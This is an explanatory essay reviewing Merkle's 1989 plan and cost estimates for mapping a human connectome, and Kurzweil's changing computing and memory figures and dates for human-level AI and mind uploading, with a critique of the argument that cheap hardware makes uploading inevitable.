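Merkle's technical report for Xerox, *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), proposes a complete map of the connections in a human brain, now called a connectome. By then biologists had mapped one whole nervous system, that of a nematode worm with 338 nerve cells, tracing every cell by eye. Merkle wanted computers to do the tracing. He thought a reasonable goal for the next ten years was to automatically analyse a cube of brain tissue 100 micrometres wide, which is less than a billionth of the volume of a human brain.

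Merkle considered a cheaper alternative: analysing one small sample from each kind of region and assuming that the rest of the region looks the same. He preferred the complete map because samples would miss the specific long-range connections, and because an adult brain takes its final form only after years of interaction with the world. He suggested that understanding what went on in Mozart's cortex as he composed might need more than a general description. For the same reasons, sampling could never produce an upload, though Merkle raised them as a question of scientific value and compared the choice to the debate over whether to sequence the entire human genome.

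Merkle wanted to trace axons and dendrites as fine as 100 nanometres across. To show the outline of such a fibre clearly, an image needs to resolve lines a tenth as wide. He therefore chose voxels (the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional image) 10 nanometres on each side. A brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres contains 1.3 × 10^21 of them.

An electron beam can pass through only a thin layer of tissue, so technicians would first cut the brain into sections one micrometre thick. A brain about seven centimetres high would yield 70,000 sections. Each would measure 14 by 18 centimetres, whereas the techniques of the time reliably produced sections of 12 by 16 millimetres. Merkle saw no barrier in principle to larger sections, which nobody had needed before. He sketched a machine with a diamond-coated blade that would work like a delicatessen meat slicer.

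Each section would still be 100 voxels thick, so an ordinary photograph would show 100 layers of detail on top of one another. To separate them, the microscopes would view every section from 300 angles, and a computer would reconstruct the layers the way a hospital CT scanner does. Neuroscientists usually avoided the problem by cutting sections ten times thinner. Merkle preferred the thicker ones because thin sections tear and warp, and because reconstruction needs only computing power, which he expected to keep getting cheaper.

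Merkle calculated the number of microscopes from the number of electrons needed. Measuring a voxel's density to one part in 128 takes about 16,000 electrons, and he tripled this to allow for the extra views, which gives 6.2 × 10^25 electrons for the whole brain. Delivering them over three years, an arbitrary period that he thought reasonable for a big project, requires a current of 0.1 amperes. A good microscope could deliver 0.1 milliamperes, so the scan would need 1,000 microscopes. Each would have 2.4 milliseconds to image a square of tissue 100 micrometres wide, too little time for the stage to stop and start. Merkle therefore proposed mounting the sections on a rotating disc that would carry them past the microscope without stopping, while the beam moved with the tissue to keep the image still.

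The raw images would fill about 10^22 bits, more than Merkle thought anyone could store within 10 to 20 years. So software would analyse the images as they arrived and keep only what he calls a "stick figure" of each neuron, which records how it branches, its type, and which neurons it connects to through what kinds of synapse. At about 100 bits for each of 10^15 synapses, the stick figures take up 10^17 bits, a hundred-thousandth of the raw images. This would be risky for someone who wanted an upload, because if the copy turned out to need a detail that the stick figure omits, there would be no stored image to recover it from.

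### The cost

Merkle aimed for a project costing less than a billion dollars within one to two decades. The table lists his cost estimates, all in late-1980s prices.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopes | 1,000 at $500,000 | $500 million |
| Cutting and handling sections | 70,000 at $100 | $7 million |
| Chips that turn images into digital data | 270,000 at $200 | $54 million |
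| Camera chips | 81,000 at $100 | $8 million |
| Optical tape | 10^17 bits | under $100 million |
| Tape drives | 30, or more if tapes must be read several times | $10 million to $100 million |
| Computing | 10,000 operations per voxel | $340 billion |

Computing costs several hundred times as much as everything else combined. Reconstructing the layers inside each section takes about 1,000 operations per voxel. Merkle based the cost on the fastest specialised chip available, a $406 part from the British company Inmos that performed 320 million operations a second. Finishing the work in three years would take 43 million of these chips. He doubled their price to cover circuit boards and other parts, which brought the total to $34 billion. The cost of recognising the neurons in the images was harder to estimate because nobody had written the program. Based on existing work and estimates of how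 much computing human vision does, he judged 10,000 operations per voxel reasonable, which raises the total to $340 billion.

He then assumed that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold per decade, which reduces the cost to $3.4 billion after ten years and $34 million after twenty. If the microscopes use half of the billion-dollar budget, the price has to fall by a factor of 680 for computing to fit into the other half. A hundredfold fall per decade is a halving every 18 months, so this would take 14 years, until 2003. The remaining items in the table could leave only $230 million for computing, which moves the date to 2005. With the slower trend in Sandberg and Bostrom's price data, the two dates become 2005 and 2007.

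The calculation is much more sensitive to the size of the voxels. Merkle's arithmetic is sound, but he assumed that the thinnest branches of neurons were about 100 nanometres across, and more recent descriptions put them at about 50 nanometres or less. His rule was that a voxel should measure a tenth of that diameter, so the voxels should be 5 nanometres across, and there would be eight times as many. Processing them would take eight times as much computing, so the price of computing would have to halve three more times, which would take four and a half years. But the scan would also need at least eight times as many electrons, which means 8,000 microscopes for $4 billion or 1,000 microscopes running for 24 years. Cheaper computers wouldn't help with that, and Merkle assumed no improvement in the microscopes' beam current because he had trouble finding reliable predictions of it, "unlike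 predictions of future computational power". He thought that microscopes would get cheaper, but he had no trend to include in the calculation.

By Merkle's figures, analysing the scan also takes more computing power than the brain has. Ten thousand operations for each of 1.3 × 10^21 voxels, spread over three years, come to 1.4 × 10^17 operations per second, which is 14 times the top of his range for the brain's capacity and 14,000 times the bottom. On those assumptions, a project with enough computing power to analyse the scan would already have enough to run the brain, so computers able to run the brain would come before the scan. The order reverses only if an upload needs far more computing than Merkle's estimate, as it does at the levels of detail favoured by Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop.

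### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Merkle says that, besides the map of connections, a modeller has to know the electrical behaviour of every synapse, which stretches of membrane can fire and at what voltage, and how chemicals in the brain alter a synapse's response over minutes or hours. He mentions these requirements near the start of his report but sets most of them aside, because dealing with them properly would have doubled its length.

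Merkle hoped to read the strength of a synapse from its appearance. Most synapses in the cortex belong to one of two visibly different types, and in every case studied, one type excited the receiving cell and the other inhibited it. In sea snails, the biologist Craig Bailey had found that a particular synapse looked different after training, and that the difference correlated with the synapse's strength. These findings justified further research, but they were thin evidence that a computer could read the strengths of 10^15 synapses from images of a human brain.

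Merkle proposed using chemical stains to identify details too small for the microscope. Some nerve poisons bind tightly to a single kind of molecule. Tetrodotoxin, for example, binds to the sodium channels that let a membrane fire, so a stain made from it would mark the stretches of axon and dendrite that can produce spikes. Other stains could use antibodies, which can be made to attach to almost any chosen molecule. But many important molecules had no stain yet, and researchers kept discovering new ones. Nobody had worked out how to apply many stains to the same tissue, and Merkle says he hasn't considered the problems this would cause. The stains would also require a separate scan with light microscopes, which he presumes would cost much less than the electron microscopy but doesn't analyse in detail.

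A good stain would make the tracing software easier to write as well. Neuroscientists had always chosen stains that show the human eye as much detail as possible, but plain outlines are easier for a computer to trace. Merkle mentions a zebrafish tissue sample in which the stain had filled the space between the cells and left their insides blank. A person would have thrown the sample out as a failure, but it was close to ideal for a program. The staining had happened by accident in a laboratory at Columbia University, and nobody could reproduce it.

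The software didn't exist. At Columbia, a project called CARTOS had worked on automatic tracing for more than a decade, and its program could follow a neuron through several sections if the image was clean and a person supervised. The only fully automatic reconstruction of any tissue was of a bed of capillaries, the smallest blood vessels, which stand out much more clearly than nerve fibres. Merkle argued that computers would eventually be able to trace neurons because people already could. He admitted that this argument doesn't establish whether it would take a few years or a few centuries. Even so, he rated the software as "close" to the state of the art because the task is narrow. The lighting never changes, the data cover the entire volume, and a cell contains only 20 or 30 kinds of structure to recognise.

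The software is the least supported part of Merkle's schedule. There were decades of data on the price of computing, and the microscopes at least existed, but for the software he had only a few partial successes and an argument that it was plausible. To test it, he sensibly urged researchers to start a small project at once, such as one on a fruit fly's nervous system or a single column of cortex, because almost every problem of design and programming would already come up there.

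### Studying brains as a route to artificial intelligence

Merkle wanted the map partly for medicine and partly for AI. He wrote that after decades of research, AI seemed no closer to common sense than when the field began. He was sure it would eventually succeed, since natural intelligence exists and people can do what nature did. But the existence of brains doesn't show how long it will take to build an equivalent. He quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who thought it might take 500 years or be just around the corner. Merkle added that if evolution needed 100 million years, people working 100,000 times faster would still need 1,000 years.

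He therefore suggested that analysing natural brains "might well be faster than rediscovering the basic principles of intelligence from scratch". Studies of the retina had already influenced computer vision, and nerve tissue had inspired the neural networks that were attracting interest again in the 1980s. The plan was to find out how brains work and then build machines on the same principles. The result would be de novo AI, developed with help from biology, rather than an upload.

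The case for this route is that Merkle could estimate what the scan would cost, which nobody could do for an unknown idea. But the scan would produce stick figures, and someone would still have to work out the principles from them. That step is as hard to date as a breakthrough in programming. The worm illustrates the difficulty on a tiny scale. Its complete wiring diagram was available when Merkle wrote, but he doesn't report that anyone had derived its behaviour from it.

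### The exchange with Thomas Donaldson

Merkle posted the energy article to sci.nanotech, an internet discussion group, in June 1989, before it appeared in print. Thomas Donaldson, who wrote about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them), replied on a cryonics mailing list. He suspected that the estimate might be off by as much as a factor of ten, but called such an error "trivia". He asked what significance a figure for the brain's computing power has.

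Merkle (1989), *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits*, a message of 28 June, preserves Donaldson's objections. Donaldson pointed out that a computer as fast as the brain would still need software, and that somebody would have to know how to connect its parts. He also questioned whether computing power is a single quantity. A machine designed for one problem solves it better than an equally complex machine designed for another, so a benchmark on one task may be no guide to performance on a different task.

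Merkle accepted that software and design were both necessary but said people would solve both. If all else failed, he argued, they could copy the brain. Once a technology could image it with molecular precision, researchers could work out what each small piece does, reproduce the pieces in a computer, and connect them as the brain does. The computer would then have human abilities even if the researchers did not understand what he called the "grand pattern".

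This is the closest Merkle comes in 1989 to describing whole brain emulation, and he offers it as a fallback. He thought researchers were more likely to build a powerful thinking machine by combining what they learned from brains with what they learned from writing programs. He also discusses only producing human abilities, and doesn't address whether the computer would be a particular person with that person's memories.

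Merkle answers the point about benchmarks by saying that the brain itself provides one. If a human brain performs a task, hardware of the same capacity can perform it too, given the right design. With a million times the capacity, a machine designed for the task could do it a million times faster or do a million copies of it at once. He adds the condition that he can look at the better design and take its good ideas, which he expected to be possible with the brain at some point.

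The argument depends mostly on that condition. A capacity figure shows that a computer of a certain size could do what a brain does if it had the right program. It doesn't help anyone find the program, so Donaldson's question remains open until somebody can read the brain's design. The molecular imaging that Merkle relied on had no projected date. In the magazine *Cryonics* (1990), Merkle reported on the first Foresight conference on nanotechnology, held in October 1989, and described the field as still "an undefined number of decades away" from its goal. The electron microscopes in his scanning report were likely to be ready much sooner, but they would show structure at 10 nanometres, and most of the local function would have to be inferred.

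Merkle also had a practical reason for publishing the number. He believed that machines far more powerful than human brains were coming. He worried less that they would turn on their makers than that they would do what they were built to do, because the people setting the tasks might be people nobody would choose for that role. He wanted people to discuss this before the hardware arrived, and an error of a factor of ten hardly matters for that purpose.

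### Repairing frozen brains, and uploading by name

Merkle joined Alcor, a cryonics organisation, in 1989. In October its magazine, *Cryonics* (1989), printed his article "Molecular Repair of the Brain". Fahy (1991), in *Molecular Repair of the Brain: A Scientific Critique*, says the article tried to show by logical and mathematical argument that cryonics is likely to be feasible. Merkle proposed that molecule-sized machines could repair the damage that freezing does to a brain. This isn't uploading, because the patient would wake up with the same living tissue, but it raises a similar question about how much information a person's brain contains.

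Merkle's answers over these years differ enormously because he was asking different questions. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle 1988) reports Thomas Landauer's measurements of how much people remember of texts, pictures, words and music. Whatever the material, people retained about two bits per second of learning, or somewhat more than 10^9 bits over a lifetime. Merkle preferred this figure to estimates of 10^13 to 10^15 bits from counting synapses, because the brain is highly redundant and not every synapse necessarily adds to its memory. He concluded that a device with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware".

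For brain repair, Merkle made a much larger estimate by counting molecules. *Information content of the brain* (hal, 1999), a message to a mailing list, summarises the calculation: 50 bits for each of 4 × 10^25 molecules, or 2 × 10^27 bits. That is 20 billion times as much as the stick figures in the scanning report, which in turn hold about a hundred million times as much as Landauer's estimate of a lifetime's memory. Merkle overestimated deliberately, because a record of every molecule would be enough whatever the physical basis of memory turned out to be. Landauer's 10^9 bits are of no use to someone scanning a brain, because his experiments measure how much people remember and don't reveal where in the brain it is stored.

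In *Cryonics* in January 1990, Donaldson objected to the molecular scale. He argued that freezing and lack of oxygen damage cells, and that a neuron's type and position already provide a good deal of information about how a device should repair it. Returning to his earlier complaint about computing power, he said nobody had specified what the computers on board Merkle's machines were meant to calculate, so no one could judge how large they had to be. He thought recognition was the hard part, since a device has to identify membranes, synapses and damaged structures before it can mend them. Moravec held that recognition programs simply lacked computing power. Donaldson replied that power takes many forms, and that only networks of many simple processors working in parallel had come close to solving recognition quickly.

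The same criticism applies to the scanning report, because Merkle allowed 10,000 operations per voxel for a recognition program that nobody had written. If the program needed ten times as many, the project would become affordable five years later.

Writers in these magazines also discussed uploading under that name. Donaldson published "Metamorphosis: An Alternative To Uploading" in *Cryonics* in May 1990, and Merkle published "Uploading Consciousness" in *Extropy* in 1993. Filiss lists Merkle's article among his references in *Uploading*. Merkle's 2013 chapter, also called *Uploading*, starts from the premise that the brain is a material object and that the laws of physics describe how it behaves. This is a reason to think that a computer could in principle work out what a brain will do next, but it doesn't establish how detailed the calculation has to be or when anyone could carry it out.

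When Merkle gives a period for reviving a person, it is much later than his dates for the hardware. In *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), he expects the medical facilities that would treat frozen patients to exist in the late 21st or the 22nd century. In 1989, he had expected computers and microscopes to be able to map a human brain within 20 years.

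## Kurzweil: one figure for human-level machines, a larger one for uploading

Ray Kurzweil gave separate capacity figures and dates for human-level machines and uploading, which neither Moravec nor Merkle had done. In 1999 he had a single estimate for the brain, about 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By 2005 he was using 10^16 for a machine with human abilities and 10^19 for a copy of one person's brain. He expected the machine by 2029 and the copy about ten years later. On his own schedule, the larger figure explains at most about half of that delay, even though computers would take roughly nine years to close a thousandfold gap at the pace he assumed.

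### Neurons, connections and firings

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil counted the connections between neurons. Kurzweil (2001) set out the sum again in *The Singularity is Near: A Book Précis*, an outline of his next book:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

This is a structural estimate in which each connection performs 200 calculations per second. That rate matches the five-millisecond reset time Kurzweil later gives for a connection, so it is closer to a connection's maximum rate than to its average.

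Kurzweil's number of neurons is close to the modern count, and his 1,000 connections per neuron is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The rate is the weak factor, at 200 to 2,000 times Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Using Carlsmith's average would lower Kurzweil's estimate to between 10^13 and 10^14 and, at one doubling a year, bring the date forward by 8 to 11 years. Kurzweil called his factors "conservatively high" and argued that even an error of several powers of ten would shift the date by relatively few years.

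*The Reason You Will Never Be Able to Upload Your Mind*, a 2025 blog post, quotes the 1999 book's forecast that a $4,000 computer would roughly match the human brain in 2019. In the 2001 outline, Kurzweil predicts that a $1,000 computer will match the brain "around 2020", which he says is in line with his earlier predictions. He also gives a date of about 2023, which comes from a formula.

To get the formula, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He fitted a curve on which the growth rate itself grows:

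calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11)

The curve gives 2.5 × 10^9 in 2000 and passes 2 × 10^16 towards the end of 2023. Its doubling time is 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2045. Without this assumed acceleration, with the doubling time fixed at 14 months, it would reach 2 × 10^16 in about 2027.

Kurzweil's assumption about which calculations to count matters more. From 2000 onwards, he counts only the kind that a simulated neural connection performs. He expected these to cost at least 100 times less than ordinary calculations, particularly on partly analogue chips. By his estimate, a factor of 100 shifts the date by up to six years, so 2023 becomes roughly 2029 if ordinary calculations are counted instead.

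### Two figures for two purposes

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil got his main figure by scaling up from programs that imitate parts of the brain, as Moravec had done with the retina, rather than by counting connections as he had earlier. In one estimate, locating sounds as well as a person does takes about 10^11 calculations per second, and the regions of the auditory cortex that do it contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. This is the method's upper limit, because if those regions contain more than 0.1% of the neurons, the total is lower.

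Another estimate starts from the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that controls practised movements. A simulation at the University of Texas reproduced the function of 10^4 cerebellar neurons with 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron. At that rate, the brain's 10^11 neurons would require 10^15 calculations per second. This is a large extrapolation, and other regions may be harder to imitate because the cerebellum, as Kurzweil notes, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times.

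He then chose 10^16 as a more conservative figure, because research into how the brain functions was still at an early stage. This is close to his 1999 figure but doesn't confirm it, because the new calculations came out 20 to 200 times lower than the 1999 figure and he added a margin to reach 10^16.

For uploading he went back to counting connections. With 10^14 connections and a reset time of five milliseconds, he gets about 10^16 signals crossing synapses every second (strictly 2 × 10^16). Detailed models of neurons suggested to him that each signal takes about 1,000 calculations to model. So:

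10^16 signals per second × 1,000 calculations = 10^19 calculations per second

The 2005 estimate uses the same count of signals as the 1999 estimate but assigns a thousand calculations to each signal instead of one. The extra calculations account for what happens inside a neuron. Dendrites can add up their inputs, but depending on how neurons are arranged, they can also multiply, average or filter them.

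Kurzweil argues that a human-level machine can do the job of a brain region without modelling its neurons. He compares the brain to the pancreas. Engineers were testing implants that measure blood glucose and release insulin, and they saw no reason to simulate each pancreatic cell. Uploading must also copy a person's knowledge, skills and personality, which may depend on the details of individual neurons and synapses. He writes only that uploading "may" need such detail, and he treats 10^19 as an upper bound.

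| Estimate | Whole brain, calculations per second | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled up from locating sounds | 10^14 | 1,000 |
| Scaled up from the cerebellum | 10^15 | 10,000 |
| Adopted for human-level machines | 10^16 | 100,000 |
| Uploading | 10^19 | 100 million |

The uploading figure assumes the same inflated firing rate as the 1999 estimate. With Carlsmith's lower spike count, the total is only 10^16 to 10^18. Kurzweil's rate is easier to defend for a simulation that updates every connection every five milliseconds, whether or not a spike has arrived. His figure is near the bottom of the range from 10^18 to 10^25 that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop participants thought an emulation would need, so it is an upper bound only if his level of detail is enough.

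Kurzweil suspected that uploads would need less computing capacity than his larger figure. Standard programs could handle support functions such as processing signals from the senses, and only the regions responsible for personality and skills would need detailed modelling. The reduction depends on how much of the brain can do without detailed modelling. If half of it can, the requirement halves, which brings the date forward by one doubling, or less than a year at his pace. If nine-tenths can, the requirement falls by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings.

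In the book's *Epilogue*, he blurs the distinction between his two figures by describing human brains as "each limited to" between 10^16 and 10^19 calculations per second. The lower figure is his estimate for human-level machines and the higher one is for uploading, but this wording makes them sound like the two ends of one uncertain measurement.

### How much memory a copy needs

Kurzweil also made two estimates of memory. For human-level ability, he starts with the roughly 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge that an expert masters. A chess master knows about that many board positions, and Shakespeare used words in nearly that many senses. If professional knowledge is 1% of what a person knows, the total is 10^7 chunks. Based on his experience building pattern-recognition systems, he allows 10^6 bits per chunk, which gives 10^13 bits, or a little over one terabyte. Both the 1% and the size of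 a chunk are rough guesses, and the result is 10,000 times Landauer's measurement of what people retain over a lifetime.

For an upload, Kurzweil allows 10^4 bits for each of 10^14 connections, to record the wiring and neurotransmitter concentrations. That makes 10^18 bits, or 125,000 terabytes. Moravec had allowed one byte per synapse, and Merkle about 100 bits in his "stick figures".

Uploading therefore needs 1,000 times as much computing power as a human-level machine and 100,000 times as much memory. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^13 bits of memory around 2018. Reaching 10^18 bits at the same price takes another 16.6 doublings, which would last until around 2035 at one doubling a year. Kurzweil expected both the memory and the computing power in the early 2030s, which requires memory to double about every ten months.

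### Learning how brains work and copying one person

Like Merkle, Kurzweil wanted to scan brains mainly to find out how they work and to build machines on the same principles, which he calls reverse-engineering. This doesn't require a record of every connection, because even a region with billions of neurons has a limited number of neuron types and repeats the same wiring patterns. Researchers could scan enough of the region to learn the patterns, study each type of neuron in the laboratory, and write a program that does the region's job. Kurzweil's main example was Lloyd Watts's model of the auditory system, which ran in real time and could locate and identify sounds.

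In 2001 he supported this with an argument from genetics. Without its repetitions, the human genome holds about 100 million bytes, so the initial design of a brain can't contain more information than that. Recording an adult brain's connections would take thousands of trillions of bytes, over ten million times as much, because a brain becomes far more complex as it interacts with the world. The brain's general methods are in the genome, while most of what makes someone a particular person is in the connections. The argument shows that the initial design is compact, though it may still be hard to work out.

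Kurzweil changed his mind about how much scientists must understand before they can copy a person. In 2001 he thought they would need to understand local processes in the brain but not necessarily all the higher-level ones, much as Sandberg and Bostrom later assumed. In 2005 he accepted that this might work in theory but thought it unlikely in practice. Scientists would have to decide which details to record, such as whether the overall level of a chemical at a synapse is enough or whether the position and shape of its molecules matter too. He thought nobody could be sure of the answer without a working simulation of human intelligence, so an upload could not come before a human-level machine. He expected such a machine by 2029, when it would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text with both.

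Kurzweil's test for a successful upload is a personal version of the Turing test, which a copy of "Jane Smith" passes if a judge can't distinguish it from Jane Smith. Like Moravec's button, this test compares only behaviour, so what Zanichelli and colleagues call a simulation might pass it too.

### Scanning from outside and from inside

Kurzweil assumed that brain scanning improves exponentially, as computing does. According to his 2005 data, the resolution by volume of noninvasive scanners was doubling about every twelve months, and image reconstruction was getting faster at a comparable rate. He liked to cite the human genome project. Critics had calculated that the work would take thousands of years at the speed of the first machines, and it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

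Even at that rate, scanning from outside the skull would improve too slowly to meet his dates. The most common method, functional MRI, tracks oxygen in the blood and could distinguish points one to three millimetres apart. Merkle's voxels were 10 nanometres wide. A voxel that size is 10^15 times smaller in volume than one a millimetre wide, a difference of 50 doublings. With one doubling a year from 2005, noninvasive scanners would reach Merkle's resolution in 2055.

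Destructive scanning was already further along than non-destructive scanning. A machine at Texas A&M University could slice and scan a mouse brain in a month at a resolution of 250 nanometres. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume, and at 10 nanometres it would have some 47 million times as many voxels as the mouse scan, so the same machine would take almost four million years. If its speed doubled every year, the time would fall to a month by about 2030. On that assumption, Kurzweil's scan could be made by the early 2030s, but only of someone willing to have their brain sliced.

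He preferred nanobots, hypothetical robots no larger than a blood cell, which is seven or eight micrometres across. Billions of them would travel through the capillaries of a living brain, record nearby neurons and connections, and send the data out by radio. Almost every neuron lies within two or three cell-widths of a capillary, so each nanobot would need to scan only a short distance.

The main obstacle Kurzweil discusses is the blood-brain barrier, the tightly packed lining of the brain's capillaries that keeps most substances out. A robot small enough to slip through would be at most 20 nanometres across and could do very little. He suggests that a larger robot could stay in the capillary and either push a thin arm through the lining, reaching up to 50 micrometres into the tissue, or scan the tissue with light. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, proposed that the robot force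 its way between the cells of the lining and repair the gap behind it.

In 2001 Kurzweil expected nanobots by around 2030. In 2005 he moved them to the 2020s, with the technology for uploading ready late in that decade. He argued that the necessary capabilities already existed in early form and that the remaining obstacles were mostly size and cost. He wrote in 2001 that machines were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade. At that rate, a device one millimetre across would shrink to eight micrometres by 2029, which fits his dates. But the trend covers only the size of components, not when a robot that small will be able to find its way through a brain and recognise a synapse. Data transfer is also a problem, because sending 10^18 bits out of the skull in one day would require about 12 trillion bits per second.

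### Why the dates are ten years apart

Kurzweil's dates for human-level machines and uploads depend on different requirements, each with its own schedule. The table gives the schedule from 2005.

| Requirement | Human-level machine | Upload of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for $1,000 | 10^16 calculations per second, around 2020 | 10^19, early 2030s |
| Memory for $1,000 | 10^13 bits, around 2018 | 10^18 bits, early 2030s |
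| Scanning | Enough of each region to learn its pattern, 2020s | All relevant detail, late 2020s |
| Understanding of the brain | Working simulation, 2029 | The same simulation, 2029 |
| Expected date | 2029 | End of the 2030s |

For uploading, Kurzweil writes that "the end of the 2030s is a conservative projection". This is later than he had predicted in 2001, when he expected complete maps of particular brains, and computers able to run them, to be possible in the third decade of the century.

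His 2005 projection has personal computers going from 10^9 calculations per second to 10^16 in 2025. That is 23 doublings in 20 years, or one every 0.86 years. The dating formula then gives the delay that the larger figure causes:

0.86 years × log2(10^19 / 10^16) = 8.6 years

The 8.6-year delay has to be counted from the year when $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second, which Kurzweil puts around 2020. By the formula, the hardware for an upload therefore arrives in 2029. Kurzweil expects human-level machines in the same year, nine years after their hardware, because the software takes longer. So although the delay is close to the whole gap between 2029 and the end of the 2030s, it doesn't account for that gap.

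Kurzweil's own date for the hardware, the early 2030s, is a few years later. His date of 2020 also relies on specialised chips and on borrowing idle computers over the internet. With ordinary processors, $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second in 2025 and 10^19 in about 2034. Even if an upload needed only 10^16, the scanner and the working simulation would not be ready until about 2029. The larger figure therefore adds between zero and five years. The rest of the gap is time he allows for perfecting the procedure, which he justifies only by saying that any technology needs it.

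The choice of a $1,000 computer affects the predicted date as much as the choice between the two figures. In the year when $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second, $1 million buys 10^19. Moravec had a reason to base his estimate on a cheap machine, because he was asking when robots would replace human workers. People hoping to survive as uploads might well pay a thousand times more, and then the hardware for uploading would be ready in the same year as the hardware for human-level machines.

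Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045 for the Singularity, depends on the smaller figure. He describes the Singularity as a transformation so deep that people can hardly see past it. Ten billion brains at 10^16 calculations per second each make 10^26, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much capacity by the mid-2040s. With a trillion dollars a year going into computing, each year's new machines would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds no clear reason why the transformation should require a billion times that capacity. It also points out that his case for the software relies on rapid growth in understanding of the brain, but he doesn't measure that growth in years or compare it with the growth of hardware.

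### What Kurzweil kept and changed by 2024

Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity is Nearer*, still predicts that a machine will pass a demanding Turing test in 2029 and that the Singularity will occur in 2045. He notes that other forecasters have moved towards his view. When he was writing early drafts of the book, the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was that human-level AI would arrive in the 2040s or 2050s. By May 2022, the consensus had moved to 2029, the same year he predicts.

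The price of computing fell more slowly than Kurzweil had predicted. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote as it did in 2005, with a doubling time of about sixteen months. His 2001 formula implies a 220,000-fold improvement between 2005 and 2023, with a doubling time already below a year. The acceleration he had built into the formula didn't happen. If a $1,000 personal computer performed 10^9 calculations per second in 2005 and that number doubled every sixteen months, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2036 and 10^19 in 2049. He had written "more than" 10^9, and if the true figure was 10^10, the dates are 2032 and 2045. Either way, a $1,000 computer that could run an upload comes after the 2030s.

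Large institutions passed his figures much sooner. Kurzweil credits a Google Cloud A3 virtual machine in 2023 with about 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second, more than twice his requirement for an upload. That figure is more plausible for a cluster of thousands of processors than for one virtual machine, but either way, computing on the scale he specified for an upload already existed.

In 2024 he writes more about extending living brains than about copying them. He expects people to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, to computers in the cloud in the 2030s. In 2005 he had called a similar process the most important form of uploading. He wrote that people would add artificial capacity to their brains until the biological part hardly mattered, "never quite noticing the transfer". Unlike Chalmers's gradual uploading, this leaves the original brain in place,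 and nobody has to copy it. In 2005 Kurzweil expected the artificial part to be billions of times more capable than the biological part by the 2040s. In 2024 he expects minds to expand "many millions-fold" by 2045.

His date for getting inside the brain may have slipped as well. In 2005 he expected the nanobots in the late 2020s. At a conference in 2019, George Gilder asked him how long it would be before everything in his brain could be collected. COSM's *Tech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil We Will Merge with Computers by 2045* reports his answer that this means going inside the brain, which will be possible "when we get to the 2030s". He went straight on to talk about thinking in the cloud, so he may have meant a connection rather than a complete scan.

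The change that most affects uploading is in how Kurzweil expects to get human-level AI by 2029. In 2005 he expected the software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain, with data from nanobots. By 2024 he credited recent advances to neural networks with many layers, which engineers train on large collections of examples and which resemble brains only roughly. Such de novo AI can pass a Turing test in 2029 without anyone having learned which details of a synapse matter. In 2005 he had counted on the 2029 machine to settle that question before anyone tried to copy a person.

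## The claim that falling hardware prices make uploading inevitable

Kurzweil dated uploading to the end of the 2030s, but he expected scientists to have a working simulation of human intelligence before they copied anyone. Other writers took similar capacity figures and dropped that condition, which left uploading mainly a matter of waiting for computers to get cheap enough. Written out in full, their argument goes like this:

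1. The brain performs a finite number of operations per second, which researchers can estimate.
2. The price of computing falls steadily, so a machine that performs that many operations will become affordable.
3. Brain scanning improves at a similar pace, so a sufficiently detailed scan will be possible by then.
4. A copy will run even if nobody understands how the brain thinks.
5. Therefore uploading will arrive by a date that anyone can calculate from the brain's capacity and the price of computing.

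The capacity figure and the price trend only give the year when someone can afford the computer. Treating that as the year of the first upload also requires accepting the claims about scanning and copying, because otherwise the scan or the program might come later. Calling uploading inevitable further assumes that someone will pay for the work and nobody will stop it.

*Downloading Consciousness* (2010), a student project on a Stanford website, gives a short version of the argument. The students estimated that a complete map of the brain would take up 20,000 terabytes and that running it would require 10^16 FLOP/s, which they believed only the world's fastest supercomputer could deliver. Assuming that processing power doubles every two years, they thought most supercomputers would probably be able to simulate a human mind accurately "within the next few years". They mention other barriers,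 but their forecast depends only on processing power and storage.

A longer version appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?*, an undated essay with a section headed "Mind Uploading is (Largely) Independent of Software Performance". The essay points out that supercomputers had already passed Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates, so a rich person wouldn't have to wait until that much computing power cost $1,000. It gives Moravec's estimate as 100,000 MIPS instead of 100 million, but supercomputers had passed the correct figure too.

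The author calls the method "Blind Replication". Someone who finds an unfamiliar machine can build another by copying the arrangement of its parts, but couldn't safely modify it without knowing how it works. On this view, uploading only has to wait for neurobiologists to work out how the brain's smallest relevant parts behave. The author argues, correctly, that simulating one neuron is less complex than simulating a network of them, but this doesn't tell us how long the neurobiologists will need.

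### Hanson's argument for copying without understanding

Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an article for the futurist magazine *Extropy*, that designing a mind may be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so hardware as powerful as a brain might exist long before anyone could write a program with human intelligence to run on it. Copying a brain would supply that program without anyone having to understand how the brain works.

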